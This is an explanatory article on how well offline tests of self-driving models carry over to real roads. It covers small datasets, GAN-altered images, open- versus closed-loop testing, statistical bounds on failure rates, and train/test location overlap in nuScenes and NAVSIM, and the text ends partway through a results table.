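# External validity of self-driving model tests on small datasets and GAN-generated images

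## What these tests measure and what they are meant to show

Self-driving models are neural networks that do part or all of the driving task, such as detecting vehicles, predicting a steering angle or planning a path. Researchers usually test them away from the road, by running them on a few hours of recorded driving or on recordings that a generative adversarial network (GAN) has altered, for example from sunshine to snow. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds for places, conditions and vehicles outside the test.

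The main reasons for testing this way are the cost and danger of driving on real roads. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) that developers would have to drive a system for hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that it causes no more deaths per kilometre than human drivers do. A change to the software can require new evidence, and the driving exposes other road users to the failures that testers are looking for.

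Researchers questioned the substitute tests early on. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, a tool that alters real driving images with simple filters and checks whether the steering changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that the altered images looked wrong. DeepTest's rain was a group of lines over a dry scene, and its fog was a dimmed picture with something like smoke mixed in. Zhang and colleagues wrote that such images make it hard to tell whether a failure comes from a flaw in the driving model or from the test itself. They used a GAN to make more convincing rain and snow, but the doubt remains because a GAN can also get a scene wrong. Unaltered recordings raise a related doubt, since a model may score well on them because it drives well or because the test is narrow and easy.

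### Three kinds of driving model

An object detector takes an image, sometimes with laser measurements, and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as car or pedestrian. The usual score, average precision, combines precision (the share of boxes that correspond to a real object) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector found). In a modular system, other software turns the boxes into a path and the path into steering and braking. Missing a parked car behind a fence lowers average precision as much as missing one in the lane ahead. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that detection scores may have little to do with planning.

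A steering predictor takes the image from a front camera and returns a steering angle. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network from 1989, and became popular again after the chip maker NVIDIA published a similar system in 2016. Testers compare the predicted angle with the one the human driver applied at the same moment. They report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference, or the root mean square error, which gives large differences more weight. A steering predictor cannot always determine the correct angle from the image alone, because at a junction the same image can require a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on the route.

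An end-to-end planner maps sensor input directly to a planned path for the next few seconds. Older papers also call steering predictors "end-to-end", but the planners researchers now study are much larger systems. As Guan and colleagues explain, many of them still compute maps and object positions internally. They count as end-to-end because training shapes those internal parts to serve the final path. Much of the early work on GAN-generated test images used open-source steering predictors, so applying its findings to a current planner already goes beyond what was tested.

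### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the driving model runs on recorded images, so its output does not affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, its actions move the vehicle and change its next input. Software engineers often call the two offline and online testing. Open-loop tests take few resources to run and need no simulator. Closed-loop tests are closer to driving, but for safety they are mostly run in simulation, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes. Bench2Drive, a common closed-loop benchmark for planners, has 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA.

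The difference matters because steering errors add up. Suppose a human driver kept to the middle of the lane throughout a recording, and a steering predictor turns slightly too far right on the first frame. In an open-loop test, the second frame still shows the road from the middle of the lane, so the error doesn't affect what the model sees next. On the road, each new frame would show the view from a little further right, and the model would soon be working from views that its training recordings hardly contain. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and the ability to recover among the things that open-loop tests cannot measure.

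Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of three open-source steering predictors in more than 700 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator. Every large open-loop error came with a severe safety violation in the closed-loop test. But many closed-loop violations occurred without any large open-loop error, so for these three networks, at least, passing an open-loop test was weak evidence of safety. The researchers also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, under which the two tests would agree, and found none where the probability of agreement exceeded 71%.

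### The datasets that recur

Udacity, an online education company, released driving videos in 2016 for a public steering-prediction competition. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) lists five training videos of 99 to 791 seconds, about 28 minutes in total. The training set has 101,397 frames from three cameras, and the test set has 5,615 frames. If the test frames come from one camera at the same frame rate, they cover less than five minutes. Ul Haq and colleagues found only sunny weather in the real test data.

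KITTI is the older and better-known collection. In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe six hours of daylight recording from one Volkswagen estate car in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, on five days in the autumn of 2011. They left night, fog and rain for later work. In an early finding about external validity from the KITTI benchmark, Geiger reported in *Are We Ready for Autonomous Driving?* that vision methods with high ranks on laboratory datasets performed below average on real streets.

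Virtual KITTI is a computer-graphics copy of KITTI videos. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, built it to change the weather or light while keeping the rest of the scene the same, with exact labels supplied by the software. They concluded that the gap between real and rendered videos was small for object tracking. *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020) repeated the comparison with updated graphics and found a similar result. Both studies tuned the tracker for each pair of real and rendered videos, so they show only that some settings give high and similar scores on a real video and its copy. An untuned tracker might behave differently on the two.

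nuScenes covers more conditions. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand, 5.5 hours in all, from 84 recordings in Boston and Singapore. Rain appears in 19.4% of the annotated frames and night in 11.6%. They designed the dataset for detecting and tracking objects, and other researchers later used it to test planners as well.

NAVSIM is a benchmark for end-to-end planners that draws on about 120 hours of city driving. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the software runs the planner once, on the images at the start of a scene, and then moves a simulated car along the planned path for four seconds. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, which this formula puts on a scale from 0 to 100:

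PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no collisions) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user through its own fault. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it does not. EP is progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car keeps a safe margin to other vehicles, and C is a comfort score based on acceleration and jerk. A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 100 × (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 92. If the same plan takes the car off the road, it scores 0. The benchmark reports the average over about 12,000 test scenes.

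NAVSIM leaves out every scene in which a car could score above 80 by simply holding its speed and direction, and every scene in which the human driver's own path scored below 80. This filtering lowers the score for holding speed and direction from 79 to 22 and raises the human score from 91 to 95. The best planner compared in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores 93.5, close to the human figure, but on four-second plans in traffic that never reacts to the car. PDMS is still an open-loop score in the sense used here, and *S2Planner* (2026) cautions that the score does not measure how a planner drives over longer stretches among vehicles that respond to it.

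PDMS still gives some information about closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues found eight planners with published scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The planner ranked third on PDMS fell to fifth in the closed loop. They attributed the drop to its caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Eight planners is a small sample, and Bench2Drive is itself a simulation, so the agreement does not show that PDMS predicts performance on real roads.

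A second version of NAVSIM is meant to be closer to closed-loop testing. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), it adds a second stage in which the planner receives synthetic images of positions the car might have reached. Images nearest to where the first plan ended count more toward the score. Generated images therefore affect the scores of current planners as well as those of older steering predictors.

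### The metamorphic test

For a recorded image, the human driver's steering angle serves as the correct answer. If a GAN adds snow to the image, there is no recorded angle for the new scene, because nobody drove that road in that snow. This is an example of the oracle problem, software engineers' term for the difficulty of knowing which output is right. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, consider it especially troublesome for machine learning, because people build such systems to answer questions that have no known answer yet.

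A metamorphic test gets round the problem by comparing two outputs with each other. A programmer who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program gives opposite values for 1.3 and −1.3. For driving models the corresponding check is that a change which should not matter leaves the output about the same:

|model(image) − model(changed image)| ≤ ε

The symbol ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10°, a steering predictor passes if it outputs 4° to the left on the sunny image and 6° to the left on the snowy one. If it outputs 18° to the right on the snowy image, the two outputs differ by 22° and the test counts a failure.

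Much depends on the tolerance. Tian and colleagues describe the trade-off: a tight one reports harmless variation as error, and a loose one lets real errors through. In the *DeepRoad* experiments, one predictor's failures in generated snow fell from 4,839 to 653 when the tolerance rose from 10° to 40°. A count of failures means little without the tolerance beside it. Tian and colleagues set theirs by a different rule, which starts from the angle that the human driver applied to the original image:

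(human angle − model(changed image))² ≤ λ × MSE

Here MSE is the model's mean squared error on the unchanged images, and λ is a number the tester chooses. The rule allows for the errors a model makes anyway, but it also tolerates larger deviations from a less accurate model.

The method assumes that the correct answer stays the same after the image is changed. Rotating an image by 30° can violate this assumption, so Tian and colleagues reported failures only for changes that should barely affect the correct steering angle. A generator that moves a lane marking also violates it, in a way that is harder to notice. The test checks whether a model's outputs are consistent, not whether they are correct, so a model that outputs "straight ahead" for every image passes every metamorphic test of this kind.

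### False alarms and false confidence

External validity can fail in two directions. Lambertenghi and colleagues name both for simulators, but the same errors arise with recordings and generated images.

A false alarm is a test failure that would not occur on the road. Suppose a generator turns a daytime street into night and blurs an oncoming car into the dark tarmac. The object detector misses the car, and the test records a failure. On a real night the car would have its headlights on, and the detector might find it easily. If so, engineers who trust the test will spend time on a weakness the model does not have.

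The opposite error is false confidence, where the model passes a test but would fail in the same situation on the road. Suppose a steering predictor errs slightly to the right on every image of a long straight road. Each error is small enough to pass an open-loop test, but on the road the errors could add up until the car drifts out of its lane. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, their open-loop tests missed many safety violations because errors do not accumulate over time when the model's output never moves the car. They ran their closed-loop tests in a simulator, but the build-up of errors is not specific to simulation. False confidence can also come from the choice of data. KITTI has no night images, so a detector's good score on it does not show how well the detector works at night.

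A single test can produce both errors at once, so a low score is not necessarily a conservative estimate. A reader judging a result can look for the causes in the following order. The questions about generated images do not apply to tests on unaltered recordings.

1. How many separate drives does the test set contain? A drive is one continuous recording by one vehicle, and its frames resemble each other, so thousands of frames may amount to only a few independent observations.
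2. Did the model see the test places during training? If so, it may have memorised the streets.
3. Does the score depend on perceiving the scene, and do models with better scores also drive better?
4. What is the generator able to change, and did it keep the objects, road and lanes of the source image in the same places?
5. When the model fails on a generated image, is the fault in the driving model or in the generator?
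6. Would another method of making the images, such as a diffusion model, a reconstructed scene or an edited photograph, avoid the generator's errors or bring new ones?
7. Does a physical vehicle pass and fail in the same situations as the test predicts?

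## Working out how much a small test set can show

A steering predictor that makes no large errors on 6,000 recorded frames may still fail on the road. Even if every frame were an independent trial, a predictor that fails once in 10,000 frames on average would pass such a test 55% of the time. A clean result rules out even less when the frames come from only a few drives.

### The rule of three

If a model fails at a rate p and the n trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

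(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well when n is above 30. For 6,000 independent frames, the bound is 3/6,000, or one failure in 2,000 frames. A predictor with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

Drug researchers use the same rule when a side effect does not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they also apply it to subgroups, such as an age group, where n is the number of patients in the subgroup. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions also apply to driving tests. An open-loop test is poorly suited to finding errors that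 build up over time, and the number of frames is a poor measure of the number of trials.

### Counting drives instead of frames

At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a car moves about 1.4 metres between frames. If a detector misses a parked van in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several people from one village, and they correct for it with the effective sample size:

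effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per drive, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two frames from the same drive. This correlation is 0 if knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if the model passes either every frame in a drive or none of them.

A test set of 6,000 frames from 20 drives of 300 frames each, with ρ = 0.1, has an effective sample size of 6,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.1) = 6,000 / 30.9, or about 194 independent frames. If the model never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%, compared with 0.05% if all 6,000 frames were independent. If it was right on 90% of frames, the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points instead of 0.8.

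Recording more frames per drive barely helps. If ρ stays at 0.1, doubling the frame rate raises the effective sample size from 194 to 197, and no frame rate can bring it above 200. Doubling the number of drives raises it to 388. If ρ is 0.5, the original 6,000 frames are worth only 40 independent ones. When a paper gives no estimate of ρ, a cautious reader can use the number of drives as n. With 20 drives and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%.

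If the 5,615 frames of the Udacity test set come from one drive and the correlation between them is 0.1, they carry about as much information as ten independent frames. The nuScenes validation set is more informative because its frames come from many short scenes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 6,019 validation frames from 150 scenes, which at the same correlation within each scene are equivalent to about 1,225 independent frames. But the whole dataset comes from 84 recordings, so some of those scenes must come from the same drive and share its weather and vehicle.

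### The bootstrap over whole drives

The bootstrap gives an interval without requiring a value for ρ. The tester draws 20 drives at random from the 20 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so some drives appear several times and others not at all. The tester computes the score on this new set, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the scores. The range of the remaining scores is the 95% interval.

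Suppose a model fails on 60 of the 6,000 frames, and all 60 are in one drive. The measured failure rate is 1%. Treating the frames as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.75% to 1.25%. In the bootstrap, 36% of the new sets leave out that drive, while others contain it two or three times, so the interval runs from 0 to 3%.

Some recent papers on planners work this way. Xiong and colleagues resampled whole nuScenes scenes 2,000 times, and *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) resamples by scenario to avoid treating correlated frames as independent. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) computes two intervals for each change in score, one by resampling scenes and one by resampling the driving logs that contain them. For a method called TOAD, the interval from resampling logs for the change in PDMS on NAVSIM's test scenes included zero, so it is unclear from those logs whether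 the method raised or lowered the score.

An interval can also show that a test set is too small to rank models. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) computed intervals by resampling its test set of only 20 base scenes 10,000 times. For the LAW planner, the intervals after successive rounds of further training overlapped. Overlapping intervals do not prove that the rounds were equally good. A bootstrap of the difference between two models on the same scenes, as in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, is a more sensitive comparison.

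If no drive contains a failure, no resampled set will contain one either and the bootstrap interval will have zero width, so the tester has to go back to the rule of three. The interval also applies to only one trained copy of a model. Training the same design again could change the score, and resampling the drives can't show by how much.

### Rare classes and rare events

An overall score can hide a complete failure on a rare class. If a test set has 6,000 labelled objects and 12 are motorbikes, a detector that misses every motorbike loses only 0.2 percentage points of overall recall. Averaging recall over classes shows the failure more clearly but adds noise. With ten classes, detecting one more or one fewer motorbike changes the average by about 0.8 percentage points.

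Twelve is a realistic number, since one study of detectors on images turned from day into night had only 12 real motorbikes. Suppose a detector finds 9 of 12. For small samples the Wilson interval is a common choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a detector that finds 9 of 12 motorbikes (p = 0.75, n = 12, z = 1.96), the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 91%. A detector that finds 6 of the 12 has an interval of 25% to 75%, so the test hardly separates the two. A detector that finds all 12 could still miss up to 22% of motorbikes on the road. These figures assume 12 different motorbikes, and one parked motorbike in 12 successive frames is closer to a single observation.

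Unusual manoeuvres raise the same difficulty for planners. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) estimates that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes. If the 150 validation scenes have the same mix, about 15 show other manoeuvres. If a planner handles all 150 without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 2% overall but 18% on the unusual scenes, which are the most likely to cause trouble.

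### A narrow interval can describe the wrong roads

All these calculations assume that the drives are a random sample of the driving that the reader cares about. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that image datasets almost never meet this condition. Their builders choose categories, such as cities or types of weather, and fill each with the images they can get. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling. It gives reliable estimates only under strict assumptions:

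- The categories account for whatever makes a scene more or less likely to enter the sample.
- Selection within each category is close to random.
- The true size of each category is known from a reliable outside source.
- Scenes that never enter the sample would give results similar to those that do.

Nobody can check the last assumption for roads that no recording vehicle has visited. More data of the same kind narrows the interval but does not correct the bias. Ten times as many daytime drives around Karlsruhe would cut the width of KITTI's intervals by about two thirds but would add no information about driving there at night.

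Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that tests on withheld images have little statistical foundation, and recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions. That conclusion is too broad for some uses. They accept that all the X-rays from one hospital in one year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its images change little from year to year. A taxi operator that picks trips at random from its own records in one city could make a similar claim about that city. A biased test set can also reveal a weakness, because a detector that misses cars in night images has a problem regardless of how the images were chosen. But a random sample is necessary for claims about how rarely a model fails.

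### What the common datasets leave out

The Waymo and BDD100K dataset sizes in this table follow from the clip counts in *Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026).

| Dataset | Recorded driving | Conditions covered | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udacity (test set) | Probably under 5 minutes | Sunny weather | Rain, night, most kinds of road |
| KITTI | 6 hours | Daylight around Karlsruhe on five autumn days | Night, fog, rain, other regions |
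| nuScenes | 5.5 hours | Boston and Singapore, with some rain and night | European roads, most unusual manoeuvres |
| Waymo Open Dataset | About 6.4 hours | Several US cities | Roads outside the United States |
| BDD100K | About 1,100 hours | Varied cities, weather and times of day | Results with higher-grade sensors |

Whether a gap in a dataset matters depends on the conditions the car will drive in. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach from ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles. It calls a dataset incomplete if it has no night images but the car is meant to drive at night. By that measure, KITTI's lack of night driving would not be a flaw when testing a shuttle that runs only by day. The paper also requires training and test data to be independent. Splitting successive frames of one video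 between the two sets violates that requirement, and recording both sets on the same streets can too.

Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets*, ask dataset builders to decide first whether researchers lack data to train a method or a trustworthy way to measure it. If measurement is the problem, the existing test data may be too easy, too small or contaminated by training data, and another thousand hours of ordinary driving would not help. Schwarzkopf and colleagues describe the field as splitting into huge, automatically labelled datasets for training and small, carefully chosen ones for testing. They argue partly from their own datasets, which they recorded to fill a gap in data from European roads.

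KITScenes LongTail, one of those datasets, has 1,000 scenarios that Wagner and colleagues recorded over two years. They looked for road closures, accidents, construction zones, night, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h, which gave the seven driving models they compared more chance to fail than ordinary scenes would have. Most of the models had average scores between 3 and 5, which corresponds to neglecting an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. The best, Alpamayo 2, scored 5.06.

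A collection of rare scenes gives a narrower interval for each kind of scene, but its average is not a failure rate for the road. To get one, the tester has to weight each kind of scene by how often it occurs:

road failure rate = Σ (share of driving × failure rate in that kind of scene)

If construction zones make up 1% of driving, and a model fails in 20% of them and in 0.5% of everything else, its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or about 0.7%. On a test set split equally between the two, its failure rate would be 10.25%. The share of driving that each condition makes up has to come from outside the test set, as in the third assumption for quota samples.

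### Testing on a second dataset

Researchers often answer doubts about a small test set by testing on a second one from another city. But the datasets also come from different cameras, with different resolutions and colours, and a model can respond to those differences instead of the driving scene.

Pavuluri and colleagues found a clear case of this in a tool that ranks video clips by how unusual they are, because fleets record far more video than people can watch. The tool uses V-JEPA 2, a video network from Meta that turns each clip into a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers masked half of the image and trained a small second network, on nuScenes clips only, to predict the full clip's numbers from the masked clip's numbers. A large prediction error was supposed to indicate an unusual clip.

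The researchers tested the same trained network on two sets of clips. The cross-dataset test had 64 clips. Of the 32 that deserved review, 13 came from Waymo, 9 from BDD100K and 10 from nuScenes, while all 32 routine clips came from nuScenes. The network's average precision was 0.89, compared with about 0.50 for a random ranking. The second test used 83 clips from nuScenes alone, 20 of which deserved review. Average precision fell to 0.29, compared with 0.24 for a random ranking.

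The tool had mostly learned to recognise nuScenes. Whatever it showed, a clip from Waymo or BDD100K had a 96.5% chance of getting a higher novelty score than a clip from nuScenes. Training on five times as much data did not help. A simple classifier trained on the same 1,024 numbers with human labels reached 0.50 on the nuScenes test, so the numbers contained some of the relevant information.

The nuScenes test is itself small, and the researchers tried only one video network and one kind of masking. On their larger pool of 437 nuScenes clips, the tool scored 0.32 against a chance level of 0.21, so it may be slightly better than random, though still far from what the cross-dataset test suggested.

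The same confound can also affect a test of a driving model. When a detector trained on nuScenes does worse on Waymo images, the cause may be the unfamiliar streets or the unfamiliar camera. Pavuluri and colleagues recommend drawing both unusual and routine clips from every dataset, so that a clip's source does not indicate which kind it is. For a detector, a similar precaution is to compare results within the second dataset, for example between day and night scenes from the same camera.

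### Why road miles alone are not enough

Driving on real roads avoids most of these doubts about sampling, but it takes an enormous distance to show that deaths are rare. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their figures for the simplest case, which amounts to the rule of three with miles as the trials. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so 95% confidence in a rate no higher than that requires

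3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years.

*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives 844 million miles for a stricter target, a rate of 0.71 deaths per 100 million miles with a safety factor of two. Measuring the rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100 cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, objected that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would need only 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but those cars would be on public roads long before anyone had shown that they were safe.

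Waymo's robotaxis have now come close to RAND's lower figure, with 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 (Clubic, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). If there were no deaths in those miles, the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, the same as the US rate for 2025 (Truck News, *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025*, 2026). But the human rate changes over time. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, and matching that would take 294 million miles without a death.

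*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them. If a tester counts deaths regardless of fault, this death raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7 and the distance needed to match the 2025 rate to about 430 million miles. The national rate is a loose comparison because it includes country roads and motorways, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets.

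The same miles are much more informative about less rare outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. That implies about 3 such crashes where about 58 would be expected, far too large a gap to be chance. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the insurers' research institute IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in a study of 50 million miles. In Austin, however, the institute found a total crash rate 4% higher than human drivers'.

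A recorded test set is tiny by comparison. At 25 miles per hour, the 5.5 hours of nuScenes would cover about 140 miles. Even if a planner drove all of it in a closed loop without a collision, the rule of three would only put its collision rate below about one every 46 miles. For this reason developers rely heavily on scenario-based testing, in which they put the vehicle into chosen dangerous situations in simulation or on a test track. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that the failures found this way do not all add equally to the risk on the road. A failure rate from chosen scenarios therefore has to be weighted using records of ordinary driving, just like one from a collection of rare scenes.

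## Checking whether the test places were seen in training

Vehicles that record driving data tend to pass through the same districts repeatedly. If one drive down a street is in the training set and another drive down it a week later is in the test set, the two sets share buildings, kerbs and lane markings even though they share no images. A driving model can recognise the street and recall its layout. Its score then overstates how well it would drive on an unfamiliar street, and confidence intervals don't account for this.

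### The distance check

The check uses the positions that the recording vehicle logged:

1. Take the vehicle's position in every test scene and every training scene, in the same map coordinates.
2. For each test scene, find the distance to the nearest training scene.
3. Report the share of test scenes that lie within a few metres of a training scene. Researchers have used 4 m or 5 m, slightly more than the width of a lane.
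4. If the share is large, divide the dataset again by region, so that each district belongs to only one set. Then retrain the model and compare the scores.

Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, write the distance in the second step as

d(v) = min dist(v, t), taken over all training scenes t

where v is a test scene. If 900 of 1,000 test scenes have a d(v) of 5 m or less, the overlap is 90%. Anyone with the positions can calculate this without running a model. A large overlap only means that a model could have memorised the test places, though. Retraining on separate regions shows whether its score depended on them.

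### Overlap in online mapping

Researchers first studied the problem closely in online mapping. An online mapping model draws the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the car from its current sensor data, so the car doesn't need a stored map. A model that reproduces a street map memorized in training defeats that purpose.

*StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that more than 84% of the validation locations in nuScenes also appeared in its training set, compared with 54% for Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that 79% of validation frames and 86% of test frames in nuScenes lay within 5 m of a training frame, compared with 45% and 42% in Argoverse 2. The builders of both datasets had divided them by time, which keeps the same car in the same position from appearing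 in both sets. That is reasonable for object detection, the task they had in mind, but it doesn't prevent the same streets from appearing in both.

Lilja and colleagues drew new boundaries by hand. They gave each set areas from every city, with a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial zones, and for nuScenes they also checked the balance of weather and time of day. The share of nuScenes validation frames within 5 m of a training frame fell to 0.9%. They then retrained several mapping models and scored them by mean average precision (mAP), which here counts a predicted line as correct if it lies within a distance limit of the true one, using limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m.

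MapTRv2, the best camera-based model on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on that dataset and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. The average loss across models was more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. *SDTagNet* (2025) later found a similar effect on Argoverse 2, with scores 15 to 20 points higher on the original split.

Another experiment by Lilja and colleagues gives strong evidence of memorisation. Mapping models usually train on only a quarter of the frames from each nuScenes drive. Training on all of them raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by no more than 0.7 on the separated one, so the extra frames helped almost only on streets the model had already seen.

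The models ranked in largely the same order on the separated split, but some conclusions about how to build them changed. Training MapTRv2 to also estimate depth added 3.2 points on the original nuScenes split but gave no significant improvement on the separated one. A developer who relied on the original split could have kept a component that mainly helped the model recognise places.

Even with separated splits, the areas covered by training and test frames can still overlap at the borders between regions, because a mapping model typically draws the road 30 m ahead and 30 m behind. Lilja and colleagues removed every evaluation frame within 60 m of a training frame, and no model's score changed by more than half a point. *MapLightning* (2026) reports that 2.1% of frames still overlapped in the nuScenes split that Yuan and colleagues used, and uses Lilja and colleagues' split instead.

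### Familiar places and familiar road shapes

Moving the test to another district stops the model from relying on memorised places, but it also makes the road shapes less familiar, because streets in the same neighbourhood often have similar layouts. Both changes can lower the score on a separated split. For each nuScenes validation frame, Hubbertz and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest training frame and how closely the frame's map resembled the most similar training map. The two measures were strongly correlated, at 0.72.

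To separate the effect of memorised places from that of unfamiliar road shapes, the researchers compared nearby and distant frames whose road shapes were equally familiar. MapTRv2's median error was still 25% larger on the distant frames in nuScenes and 7% larger in Argoverse 2. For MapQR, another mapping model, it was 57% larger in nuScenes. Memorised places therefore account for part of the loss in accuracy. Unfamiliar shapes also matter. Across individual frames, MapTRv2's error correlated more strongly with the unfamiliarity of the road shape (0.57) than with distance (0.38).

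A tester can also run this check without retraining, by grouping the existing results according to whether the training drives covered the area. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) did this for a mapping model that also uses aerial images. Of the 6,019 validation frames in nuScenes, 5,295 lay mostly inside the area covered in training. On the other 724, the model scored 54.0 mAP when mapping only the nearer surroundings, close to the 54.7 it reached when retrained on a separated split. However, the 54.0 rests on few frames, and their road shapes may also be less like those in training.

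Overlap may do less harm in other tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggested that it might not be a problem for object detection, because the cars and pedestrians differ from one drive to the next while the map stays the same. A planner falls somewhere in between, because it has to respond to traffic but also stay on the road, and a memorised layout could help it stay on the road.

### The overlap in NAVSIM

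In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) checked the first version of NAVSIM in November 2026 and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Dropping those scenes would leave only about 1,260 of the 12,146, so they drew a new split. It assigns each region to a single set, keeps all four cities (Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore) in every set, and reduces the overlap to 0.2%.

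They trained four planners on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. DrivoR, introduced in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026), has no explicit internal map. Ego-MLP is a small network that receives only the car's own motion and past path. It cannot recognise a place, so any drop in its performance must have another cause, such as the different mix of training scenes.

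Scoring each planner on the test set of its own split almost hides the effect. LTF loses only 0.3 points of PDMS, and Ego-MLP gains 2.3. But the two test sets cover different streets. A third of the original test scenes and more than half of the new ones are from Las Vegas, so one set may be easier than the other.

Poh and colleagues therefore compared both versions of each planner on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on. The version trained on the original split may have trained on other drives through the same places, while the version trained on separate regions had not. The last two columns of the table divide the scenes by whether a training drive in the original split had passed within 5 m in nearly the same direction.

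| Planner | PDMS, original split | PDMS, separate regions | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed (6,769 scenes) | Loss elsewhere (1,172 scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

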